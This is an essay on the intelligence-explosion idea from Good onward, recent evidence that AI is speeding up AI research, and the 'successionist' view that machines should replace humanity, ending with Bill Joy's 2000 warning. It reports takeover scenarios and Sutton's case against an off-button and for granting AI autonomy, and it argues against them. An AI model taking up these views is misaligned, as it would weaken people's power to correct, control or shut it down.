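Good knew there might be a ceiling to machine intelligence, but he thought it "odds on" that there wasn't one. An editor of the 1962 book added a note to his essay saying some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's claim as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. One reason to expect these returns to fall is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Another is that they have to test their ideas, and a researcher who thought a hundred times faster would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

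Another objection, from history, is that people have long used tools to make better tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding points out that companies such as Intel already improve themselves in this way, and that each is a small part of a world economy on which it entirely depends. In his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that tools which improve one another often change the overall rate of growth, since such bursts of improvement usually run out.

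The reply is that in all these cases the people stayed the same. Intel's chips became vastly faster, but the engineers who designed the next chip thought no faster than their predecessors, and training more of them took decades. If the designers are software, each improvement also produces better designers, which can be copied. A machine of the kind Good defined would do all of the work, not just speed up parts of it as past tools did.

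This is a good reason to think that estimates of the multiple based on history are too low, but it doesn't show that the multiple is above one. More and better researchers would still have to share the computers and would still use up the easy ideas. We would have to measure whether they could find new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Good's forecasts and his change of mind

In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He was a little more cautious in his 1965 paper, where he wrote that it was more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but not against his argument, since the argument contains no date. Forecasts like his later helped to discredit the subject.

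In 1965 Good also thought that we needed the machine, and he opened his paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building one early. Barrat connects this with the dangers of the Cold War. In 1998, when Good was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good recalls his opening sentence and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks that international competition stops us from preventing the machines from taking over, and he writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

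He despaired mainly because he had come to believe that countries would build the machine whether or not they knew how to control it, and much less because of doubts about whether it would be docile. His belief is close to Dung's premise about incentives.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI now does a growing share of AI research, so people can begin to measure what Good could only guess at. Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

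*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in the original results, and the new results show some abilities still improving exponentially. Individual estimates can be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours early in the year, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had guessed in January that the figure would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low.

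Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for Good's argument because choosing what to research next is such a task, and developers find it harder to train models on work that cannot be checked automatically.

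It is also unclear how long a time horizon AI would need before it could do the research alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the required length is unclear even for programming, and that perhaps no finite time horizon would be long enough. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

A more direct test is whether AI research has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that a small team spent at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate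 that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

The figure of two is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other ways of analysing the data. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the most important reasons for the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

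Even doubling the pace of AI progress, which may sound modest for an intelligence explosion, would take an enormous increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so to double overall progress they have to improve it perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates around ten times, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

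If she is right, the bottlenecks are real, since ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. But the reply to the objection also looks stronger than before, because AI supplied the extra labour quickly, and no company could have hired that many people.

On METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously had in two. In the terms of the numerical example, the latest gain was about twice the one before, which is a multiple well above one. But this is only one observation, and human staff and a growing supply of computers contributed to the gain. If progress continues at the new pace, the next multiple will be one. It could fall below one, because Cotra's reasoning implies that AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace from dropping.

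The AI Futures Project expects the acceleration to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to Good's definition.

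These forecasts share a weakness in that METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else did. METR published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors. Its simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and some of those methods use employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. Even if the forecasts are wrong by several years, Good's intelligence explosion would still be close.

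The evidence also suggests that Good was wrong about how an intelligence explosion would start. He expected people to build a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual task, which would then design its successors. Present models can't yet design a useful test for other models, but they are already speeding up the research that will produce the next ones. People may therefore get less warning than he assumed, because this speedup has begun before anyone has built an ultraintelligent machine.

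Lifland and colleagues don't expect Good's proviso to hold either. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave us in a very bad position. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. By 1998, Good thought international competition would defeat any attempt to prevent the machines from taking over.

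## People who welcome replacement, from Moravec to the successionists of 2026

By 1998 Good expected machines to take over and despaired, but Hans Moravec was cheerful about the same prospect. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had helped to set up the Robotics Institute. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" would replace humans, and he argued that people should help evolution along in that direction.

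### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec spent the 1970s trying to make a robot cross a room. By 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet, according to *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile in *Wired*. Programs that solved calculus problems or played draughts were much more successful. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, attributes the difference to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so we do both superbly and hardly notice. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and we are bad at it, so machines soon caught up with us at it.

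Moravec therefore used eyesight, not chess, to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. The retina has four layers of nerve cells that detect edges and movement, and scientists understand it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system. Robot vision programs also detect edges and movement, so he could compare the two. He estimated that a computer would need to do about a billion calculations a second to match the retina. He multiplied this by ten thousand to scale up to the whole brain, which gave ten trillion calculations a second. In 1994 that would have taken ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers.

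Moravec based the date on how fast computers were improving. He estimated that machine calculation had become a thousand times faster every twenty years for most of the century. A personal computer had to become a million times faster to match a brain, which would take two of those twenty-year periods, or about forty years from 1994. He expected robots to reach human ability in four stages.

| Period | Million instructions per second | Comparable to | New ability |
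|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Getting around and handling objects in ordinary places |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Trying out actions in a simulation first |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The retina may not be typical of the brain, and the computing needed to detect edges may be a poor guide to the computing needed to remember a face or follow a conversation. But if computers get a thousand times faster every twenty years, an estimate that is a thousand times too low makes the predicted date only twenty years too early.

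Moravec knew that a fast computer also needs the right software. His biggest mistake was to expect it to come from robotics, with engineers adding abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them. He told Platt that by about 2010 robots would be cleaning bathrooms and repairing cars, but in 2026 AI is much better at writing software than at either. Progress came mostly from training on what people had written, which gave machines language and reasoning before they could do manual work well.

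Moravec had also changed his dates before. In the 1970s he thought machines might match humans by the mid-1980s, and in about 1978 he added twenty years. But the 2030s no longer look early for human-level machines, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### From genes to culture

Computing power affects only how capable machines can become. Moravec based his argument that they would become independent of people on how information passes from one generation to the next.

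For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly all the information passed from one generation to the next. Humans added culture, which they store in brains, libraries and now computers. Culture has changed much faster than genes, especially since the invention of printing. It still needs living people to carry it on, but machines do more of that work every year. Moravec argues that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture will then pass from machine to machine without us.

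Moravec goes further than Butler, whose machines evolved because people bought the useful ones, and so always needed buyers. But Moravec has shown only that culture could outlast people. Machines that can manage without us may still keep us around or obey us, so he needs another reason to think they will push us aside.

Moravec welcomed replacement because he saw the machines as our children. In 1987 he wrote that we could take pride in them "when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). He told Platt that robots would learn everything from us and imitate our goals, and so would take after us as children take after their parents. When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec answered that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

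Calling machines our children assumes that much of the alignment problem, the problem of giving machines goals like ours, will solve itself. Children usually take their parents' place without killing them for their property. They also resemble their parents in ways that nobody has to arrange. They are born able to love and feel pity, and to learn the rest from the people around them. A machine's goals will resemble ours only if its makers succeed in giving it such goals.

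### A long retirement, then a takeover

Moravec expects robots to start by taking people's jobs, and he doesn't expect them to revolt. Companies would then have plenty to sell but few customers who could pay. He proposes taxing the robot companies and paying everybody a pension, with the retirement age lowered gradually to birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

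People still rule during this retirement. Only humans can vote, and they make laws that programmers build into the robot companies' software so that the companies have no wish to cheat. The laws also require honest companies to band together against any that go wrong. Moravec sees nothing wrong with keeping very intelligent machines in bondage, because engineers can build a robot to enjoy it.

People who want to turn themselves into machines have to leave Earth. They give up their vote, pension and legal standing as humans in return for enough money to settle in space. Companies also move their research to the asteroids, where energy is cheap and nobody minds the danger.

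Moravec thought humans would lose control at this point. If a company on Earth went bankrupt while its research division was still out among the asteroids, nobody would supervise the division any more. He told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would redesign themselves and compete for matter and sunlight. In time they would want the Earth as well, and Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

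The bankruptcy illustrates Moravec's argument that human laws hold only where someone enforces them. Among machines that nobody supervises, those that obey a burdensome old law will tend to lose to those that drop it, even if none of them hates people. One such group might be enough for a takeover. Moravec's account therefore covers the control and divergence steps, which Butler had mostly assumed. Governments might be able to prevent the takeover by refusing to let companies put self-copying machines where nobody can stop them. When Platt suggested to Moravec that the whole system of laws was unstable, Moravec agreed and said that writing those laws well would be the most important thing humanity ever does.

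Moravec found another consolation in the thought that the machines would be curious about their origins and might simulate all of human civilisation down to the atom. People disagree about whether a perfect copy of a dead person is that person or somebody new, and if it is somebody new, the simulation would not benefit the dead.

### Minsky's answer and Weizenbaum's objection

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) answers its title question near the end: "Yes, but they will be our children."

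Minsky starts from the limits of the human body. Better medicine has raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which stays at about 115 years. To show that the brain has limits too, he cites Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed many memory experiments and found that people never learned and kept more than about two bits of information a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold.

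Minsky proposes replacing worn-out body parts with better ones, starting with organs like the heart and ending with the whole brain. We would then be "making ourselves into machines", so he sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us.

This is a good answer for people who convert themselves one part at a time. But Minsky also writes about new minds that people would design from scratch. These might think a million times faster than we do. He calls them our children too, though they would not continue anybody's life. Some people would also refuse to convert. When Minsky tried out his ideas on audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. This worried him, and it suggests that a great many people would still be human when the new minds arrived.

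Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who did not call for violence. But Weizenbaum had a serious point if he meant that both books rank some kinds of being above others and treat the disappearance of the lower kind as progress. Readers who accept such a ranking have less reason to object when somebody proposes to act on it.

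The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" for Moravec's ideas in *The New York Review of Books*, and the software engineer Bill Joy later read Moravec with alarm. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge praised Moravec, saying that he put all other technological optimists to shame.

### Page, Sutton and Faggella

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Philosophers use the word, by analogy with "racist", for someone who treats a being worse merely because of its species. Musk ended their friendship because Page considered digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026).

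Richard Sutton has made the case at greater length. He is a Canadian computer scientist who in March 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, a method in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that AI, or humans whom AI has enhanced, will succeed us:

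- Humanity has no common government or agreed view of how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at the human level.
- In the long run, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

The first step, that nobody can stop everyone else, makes the same point as Dung's premise about incentives. The last step is the weakest. Among humans, power goes to people with money, allies or armies, and a country's leader is rarely its cleverest person. Sutton can reply that machines may surpass people in intelligence by far more than any person surpasses another, and that clever machines could get money and allies too. But these replies show at best that the last step is likely, and Sutton calls the conclusion inevitable.

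Sutton also thinks we should welcome replacement. In *The future of AI*, he writes that AI is the next big step in the development of the universe and that we should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He opposes fear-driven central control of AI and prefers cooperation between many independent parties, as he does in human politics. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 event in Toronto that giving advanced AI its autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

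Like Moravec and Minsky, Sutton compares AI systems to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off when it did something wrong. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Both remarks appear in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an extract from an essay by David A. Price in *The Wall Street Journal*. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* also covers Price's essay. Despite the word "secretly" in that title, Sutton has always been open about his views.

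Parents have no such button, but they do restrain young children, for example by putting a fence around the pond. When the child grows up, the police and courts take over some of that restraint. If an adult son planned to kill his parents, nobody would say that stopping him was a failure to let him grow up. The comparison with children supports giving a machine more freedom as it proves trustworthy, but not giving up control in advance.

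Dan Faggella, an American entrepreneur and podcaster, is choosier about who should succeed us. He wants a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1994. By this Faggella means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It must be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Many possible machines would fail this test, so Faggella has good reason to fear a careless race to build them, and he has called for international coordination. In practice, he can agree with opponents of replacement about most of what governments should do now.

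Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's AI company xAI, went further. Torres reports that Druggan wrote on X that people should build a worthy successor and "accept that fate" even if that successor used the atoms of our bodies to build data centres. Musk fired him soon after hearing about the post.

### Musk and the bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then stops. On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be true, this time without expressing hope or regret. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* prints both posts and raises the question of whether he had given up.

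On 5 October 2026 Musk went further. When someone remarked that he was already talking about superintelligence in 2014, he replied that spreading it to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while still pointing to the risks of AI.

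Many people read the post as a call to replace humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several of these reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post "terrifying" and said that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. He also argued that bootloaders exist to be replaced, so Musk was at least conceding that we will be. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species.

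Musk claims less than this, since he doesn't say in the post that humans should die out or that anyone should hand power to AI. He calls the spread of superintelligence *a* condition of success, so there could be others, such as humans reaching the stars too. He doesn't state outright that humanity is a bootloader, though after his 2025 post it would be odd to think he doubts it. A bootloader also stays on the computer after it has finished, so the comparison doesn't imply that anyone will eliminate humanity.

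But Marcus is right that comparing humanity to a bootloader leaves us nothing further to do. A bootloader succeeds if the system starts, whatever happens to the bootloader afterwards. Anyone who judges humanity that way could call its history a success even if every human then died miserably. Musk may not judge it only that way, and one sentence is too little to tell. His attitude has clearly changed, since he hoped in 2014 that the prediction was false, but when he made much the same prediction in 2026, he described a way it could turn out well.

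### The argument for handing over

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir". They believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it would be wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values. Torres quotes her definition and also mentions an article on the subject by the statistician Olle Häggström. Few of the people described so far hold every part of this view. Moravec, for one, wanted strict laws for machines on Earth. But their reasons fit together into one argument:

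1. Machines will replace us whatever we do.
2. What matters is minds, or what is valuable in them, and not biology.
3. Machines could have more of it than we do.
4. So we should hand over to them.

Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome anything. Death is inevitable, but few people conclude that we should hasten it. If replacement is inevitable whatever we do, there is also no point in telling us what we should do. Moravec ran into this problem when he spoke to Platt. He said that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and a moment later that he was only suggesting we give people a choice.

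Successionists can reply that we are bound to have successors but can still influence what they are like. This position is sensible, and it explains why Faggella cares so much about worthiness. But it supports shaping the successors carefully, which may take a long time. If machines took over in 2500 rather than 2035, everyone now alive could live out their lives first, and so could their grandchildren.

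Believing that replacement is inevitable can also help to make it so. Wright observes that AI companies justify their race by saying that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first, which assumes that somebody will build it. The people who could slow the race will not try if they all think it cannot be slowed. In November 2026, as AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that he did not prefer permanent rule by AI but could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he continues to work on AI.

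The second premise is stronger. As a schoolboy, Moravec asked another student to imagine a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person doesn't seem to disappear at any single step, so perhaps the result is still a person, even with no living neurons. Many people find this convincing. If it is right, it would be wrong to torture a machine that could suffer, whatever it was made of.

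But even if biology has no special value, it doesn't follow that only the amount of mind in the world matters. A mother doesn't love her son for being made of carbon, but she still wouldn't swap him for a cleverer boy, because he is the one she cares about. In the same way, people can care about the particular people who exist, and about their languages, families and unfinished projects.

Page would presumably call this speciesism, and racists also think it natural to prefer their own kind. But racism is wrong largely because of what it does to its victims, and a decision not to build a superintelligent machine has no such victim, because the machine doesn't exist. If some machines already have experiences, we may owe them decent treatment, as we do animals, but we don't have to let them run the world. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humanity in "The Human Prejudice".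 He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank humans against other beings, and that people have to judge from a human one. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us, and thought that humans who sided with them would have forgotten whose side they were on.

Williams doesn't settle the matter. A preference for your own kind can become an excuse for doing terrible things to others, and successionists are right to worry about what people might do to conscious machines. But that is a reason to limit how humans treat machines, and we can accept such limits without letting them replace us.

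Machines also may not be conscious, which would undermine the third premise. Minsky dismissed this doubt because he thought that philosophers who deny that machines can think or feel always assume "some magical spark" with no detectable properties. He believed that thinking consists of many processes working together, and that a machine with enough of them would have whatever we have. Platt reports a similar answer from Moravec, who asked how anyone could prove that a machine was not conscious if it said it was and behaved as if it was.

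Even if Minsky is right that machines can be conscious, the ones that replace us might not be. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It feels nothing, makes no art, and does science only when that helps it make more paperclips. George Eliot's narrator imagined successors that were also unconscious in 1879. Moravec's question doesn't help either, because if nobody can prove that a machine isn't conscious, the opposite can't be proved either, and it would be reckless to do something irreversible on a guess.

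Competition might not favour kindness or happiness either. Moravec expects the machines in space to stay decent, because they will live for a very long time and a reputation for honesty will bring them partners. That is a good reason to be honest with useful partners, but not to be kind to people who have nothing to offer. In the same talk, Moravec says that humans who wait too long on slow Earth before joining the machines may routinely be eaten.

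Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Another family might be happier in your house than you are, and they might have more children, but you needn't give it to them. To get from "they would be better off" to "we should hand over", a successionist has to add that we must always do whatever produces the most value, whoever loses by it. Some moral philosophers believe this, but most people don't, and it would demand large sacrifices of them even if there were no machines to hand over to.

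Most people have not agreed to be replaced, and the successionists have asked hardly anyone. Torres says that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital beings to take over, which is an exaggeration, since much of the same article is about people who do. Moravec told Platt that the market would take care of consent, because people would choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. But buying a cleaning robot isn't agreeing to the end of humanity, and people who never buy one would lose just as much. When Platt asked about people who don't want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

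Replacement would take away every later generation's power to change course, so respect for future people is a reason to be more careful about it. Successionists might answer that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution either, and that no generation has a right to fix the future for all later ones. There is some truth in this, but the generations after the Industrial Revolution could still change course by arguing about what industry had done and passing laws against some of it.

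Moravec also told Platt that biological humans will not last forever, because sooner or later a comet, a disease or a change in the Sun will wipe us out, and only radically changed beings could survive. This is a good argument for having some successors eventually, perhaps far away, but it doesn't require them to take our place while we are still here.

Moravec's plan to keep Earth for humans and let the machines have the rest of the universe could serve as a compromise. Earth is such a tiny part of the universe that even someone who cared only about the total amount of mind would lose almost nothing by leaving it to us. A successionist who accepted this could have nearly everything they wanted without replacing anyone against their will. Moravec objected that the machines would eventually come back for Earth, but this prediction gives us no reason to want them to.

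### Transformed humans and a misleading label

Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, thinks "AI successionism" is a dangerously narrow label. It covers people who want new machines to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres says the label obscures a larger group who also want posthumans to take over, but who want to become those posthumans by enhancing their bodies or copying their minds into computers. Many in this larger group reject AI successionism, so a journalist who writes only about successionists may make those who reject it look like defenders of humanity.

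Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the wider movement TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. The T stands for transhumanism, the project of using technology to re-engineer humans. Torres was active in the movement for ten years. Torres gives the examples of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity to "transcend its physical limitations".

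The two groups want different things, and Minsky shows why the difference matters. If he is right that a person can survive having every part replaced, the people who convert lose nothing and are not themselves replaced, whereas new machines that take over from us would not continue anyone's life. Moravec belongs to both groups, since his space machines include former humans as well as former companies, and he expected that after a while nobody would be able to tell which were which.

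Torres argues that the difference matters little to everyone else, because ordinary humans would be useless in a world run by posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres therefore finds it "totally implausible" that humans and posthumans could coexist for long, and calls both camps pro-extinctionist.

This part of the argument is weaker because it is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and it needs the control and divergence steps as much as any argument about AI does. Former humans might keep some affection for the rest of us, especially if their parents or friends had stayed behind. Somebody who wants to copy their mind into a computer, and hopes that everyone else can stay as they are, may be badly mistaken about the consequences without favouring extinction. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our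 species should die out, but Amodei may not believe that it should.

It is hard to say how many people hold either view. Torres describes the replacement view as "pervasive" in Silicon Valley, but the evidence consists mostly of quotations from well-known people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that successionism might attract people who build AI because they want to think of themselves as good while doing work that might end in disaster. Most of them ease the discomfort by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better if responsible people build AI first. Successionism eases it more thoroughly, because if replacement is good there is no disaster to feel guilty about. He says it helps to believe that humans aren't worth much anyway. Moravec came close to this view when he asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same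 old human soap opera".

Kulveit's explanation doesn't refute successionism, because a belief can be comforting and still be true. Humans also have an obvious motive to believe that humans should stay in charge. But a person whose salary, reputation and life's work depend on building the successor is badly placed to judge whether it is worthy, and will often be the one who decides when to switch it on.

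## Why most AI researchers ignored the idea: Bill Joy's article and the years to 2015

In April 2000, *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published a long warning about it by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had earlier led work on Berkeley Unix, an operating system that helped run the early internet, and at Sun he had helped create the programming language Java. He now feared that he was making tools for a technology that "may replace our species".

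In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his alarm to a hotel bar in autumn 1998, where he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil. Kurzweil gave him part of his own forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

One passage that Kurzweil quoted troubled Joy most. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for humans to run and turning the machines off would "amount to suicide". This happens without people handing over power or machines seizing it. The treatise in *Erewhon* makes a similar argument about steam engines and food. Only after reading the passage did Joy learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three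 people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw that this did not answer the argument.

He then read Moravec's latest book, *Robot*, which compares humans to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge formed at Panama, mammals from the north wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robot companies in a completely free market, without the taxes he favoured, would similarly drive the price of land and energy beyond what humans could afford. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he trusted, what he thought. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

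### Self-replication and relinquishment

Joy's own argument covers robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). He worried that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so that one robot, unlike a bomb, could become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, whereas he thought a small group might misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Companies were developing them for profit, which would make them hard to stop.

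Joy expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough to achieve what Moravec and Kurzweil predicted. Once an intelligent robot existed, he wrote, it would be "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

That step is larger than Joy suggests. A virus copies itself with the machinery of the cell it infects, but a robot would need the whole chain of industry that Cotra and Lee argue about. Joy's other two dangers, an engineered plague and a "gray goo" of tiny machines that consume all living things, could cause extinction but not replacement. Self-replication makes a mistake hard to undo and affects whether machines could become independent of us, but bacteria show that copying oneself well is not enough to take control of the world.

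Joy's own career gave him a better reason to expect trouble. He had spent it trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and he doubted that a robotic successor to humans would work as its designers intended.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected escaping into space because most people would stay behind, and building defensive shields because the shields would be dangerous too. He modeled relinquishment on the American decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally, which treaties later extended to other countries. Under his plan, inspectors would check that laboratories complied, and scientists would swear an oath like a doctor's and report colleagues who broke it.

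The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy thought. The Soviet Union signed it and went on making the weapons in secret. Biological weapons, unlike intelligent machines, also had no consumer market. A ban on intelligent machines would have to withstand governments that cheat and, as Joy admitted, companies that want to keep their commercial secrets.

### The replies

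In mid-April 2000, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accuse Joy of tunnel vision (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They recall that futurists in the 1950s promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but left out the protesters, regulators, treaties and neighbours of Chernobyl that greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food, they add, had looked just as unstoppable a year before Joy wrote, but since then consumers had organised boycotts and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

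They also thought Joy was counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old.

Joy did leave out most of the ways people resist a technology. But people turned against nuclear power partly because of accidents they survived, and they could refuse to buy genetically modified food. Such resistance would fail if the first serious AI accident were irreversible, or in Kaczynski's scenario, where nobody boycotts the machines because each user is better off with them. Brown and Duguid add that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells helped prevent the disasters they predicted, because society heeded their warnings. If so, taking warnings seriously makes society safer, and Brown and Duguid do thank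 Joy for his. Their description of robots was fair in 2000, but it couldn't show what robots would be able to do by 2030.

Joy's remedy, relinquishment, found little support even from people who accepted his premises. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computer science laboratory at MIT, objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, calls this objection shortsighted and shares Joy's worry about self-replication, but he rejects relinquishment too.

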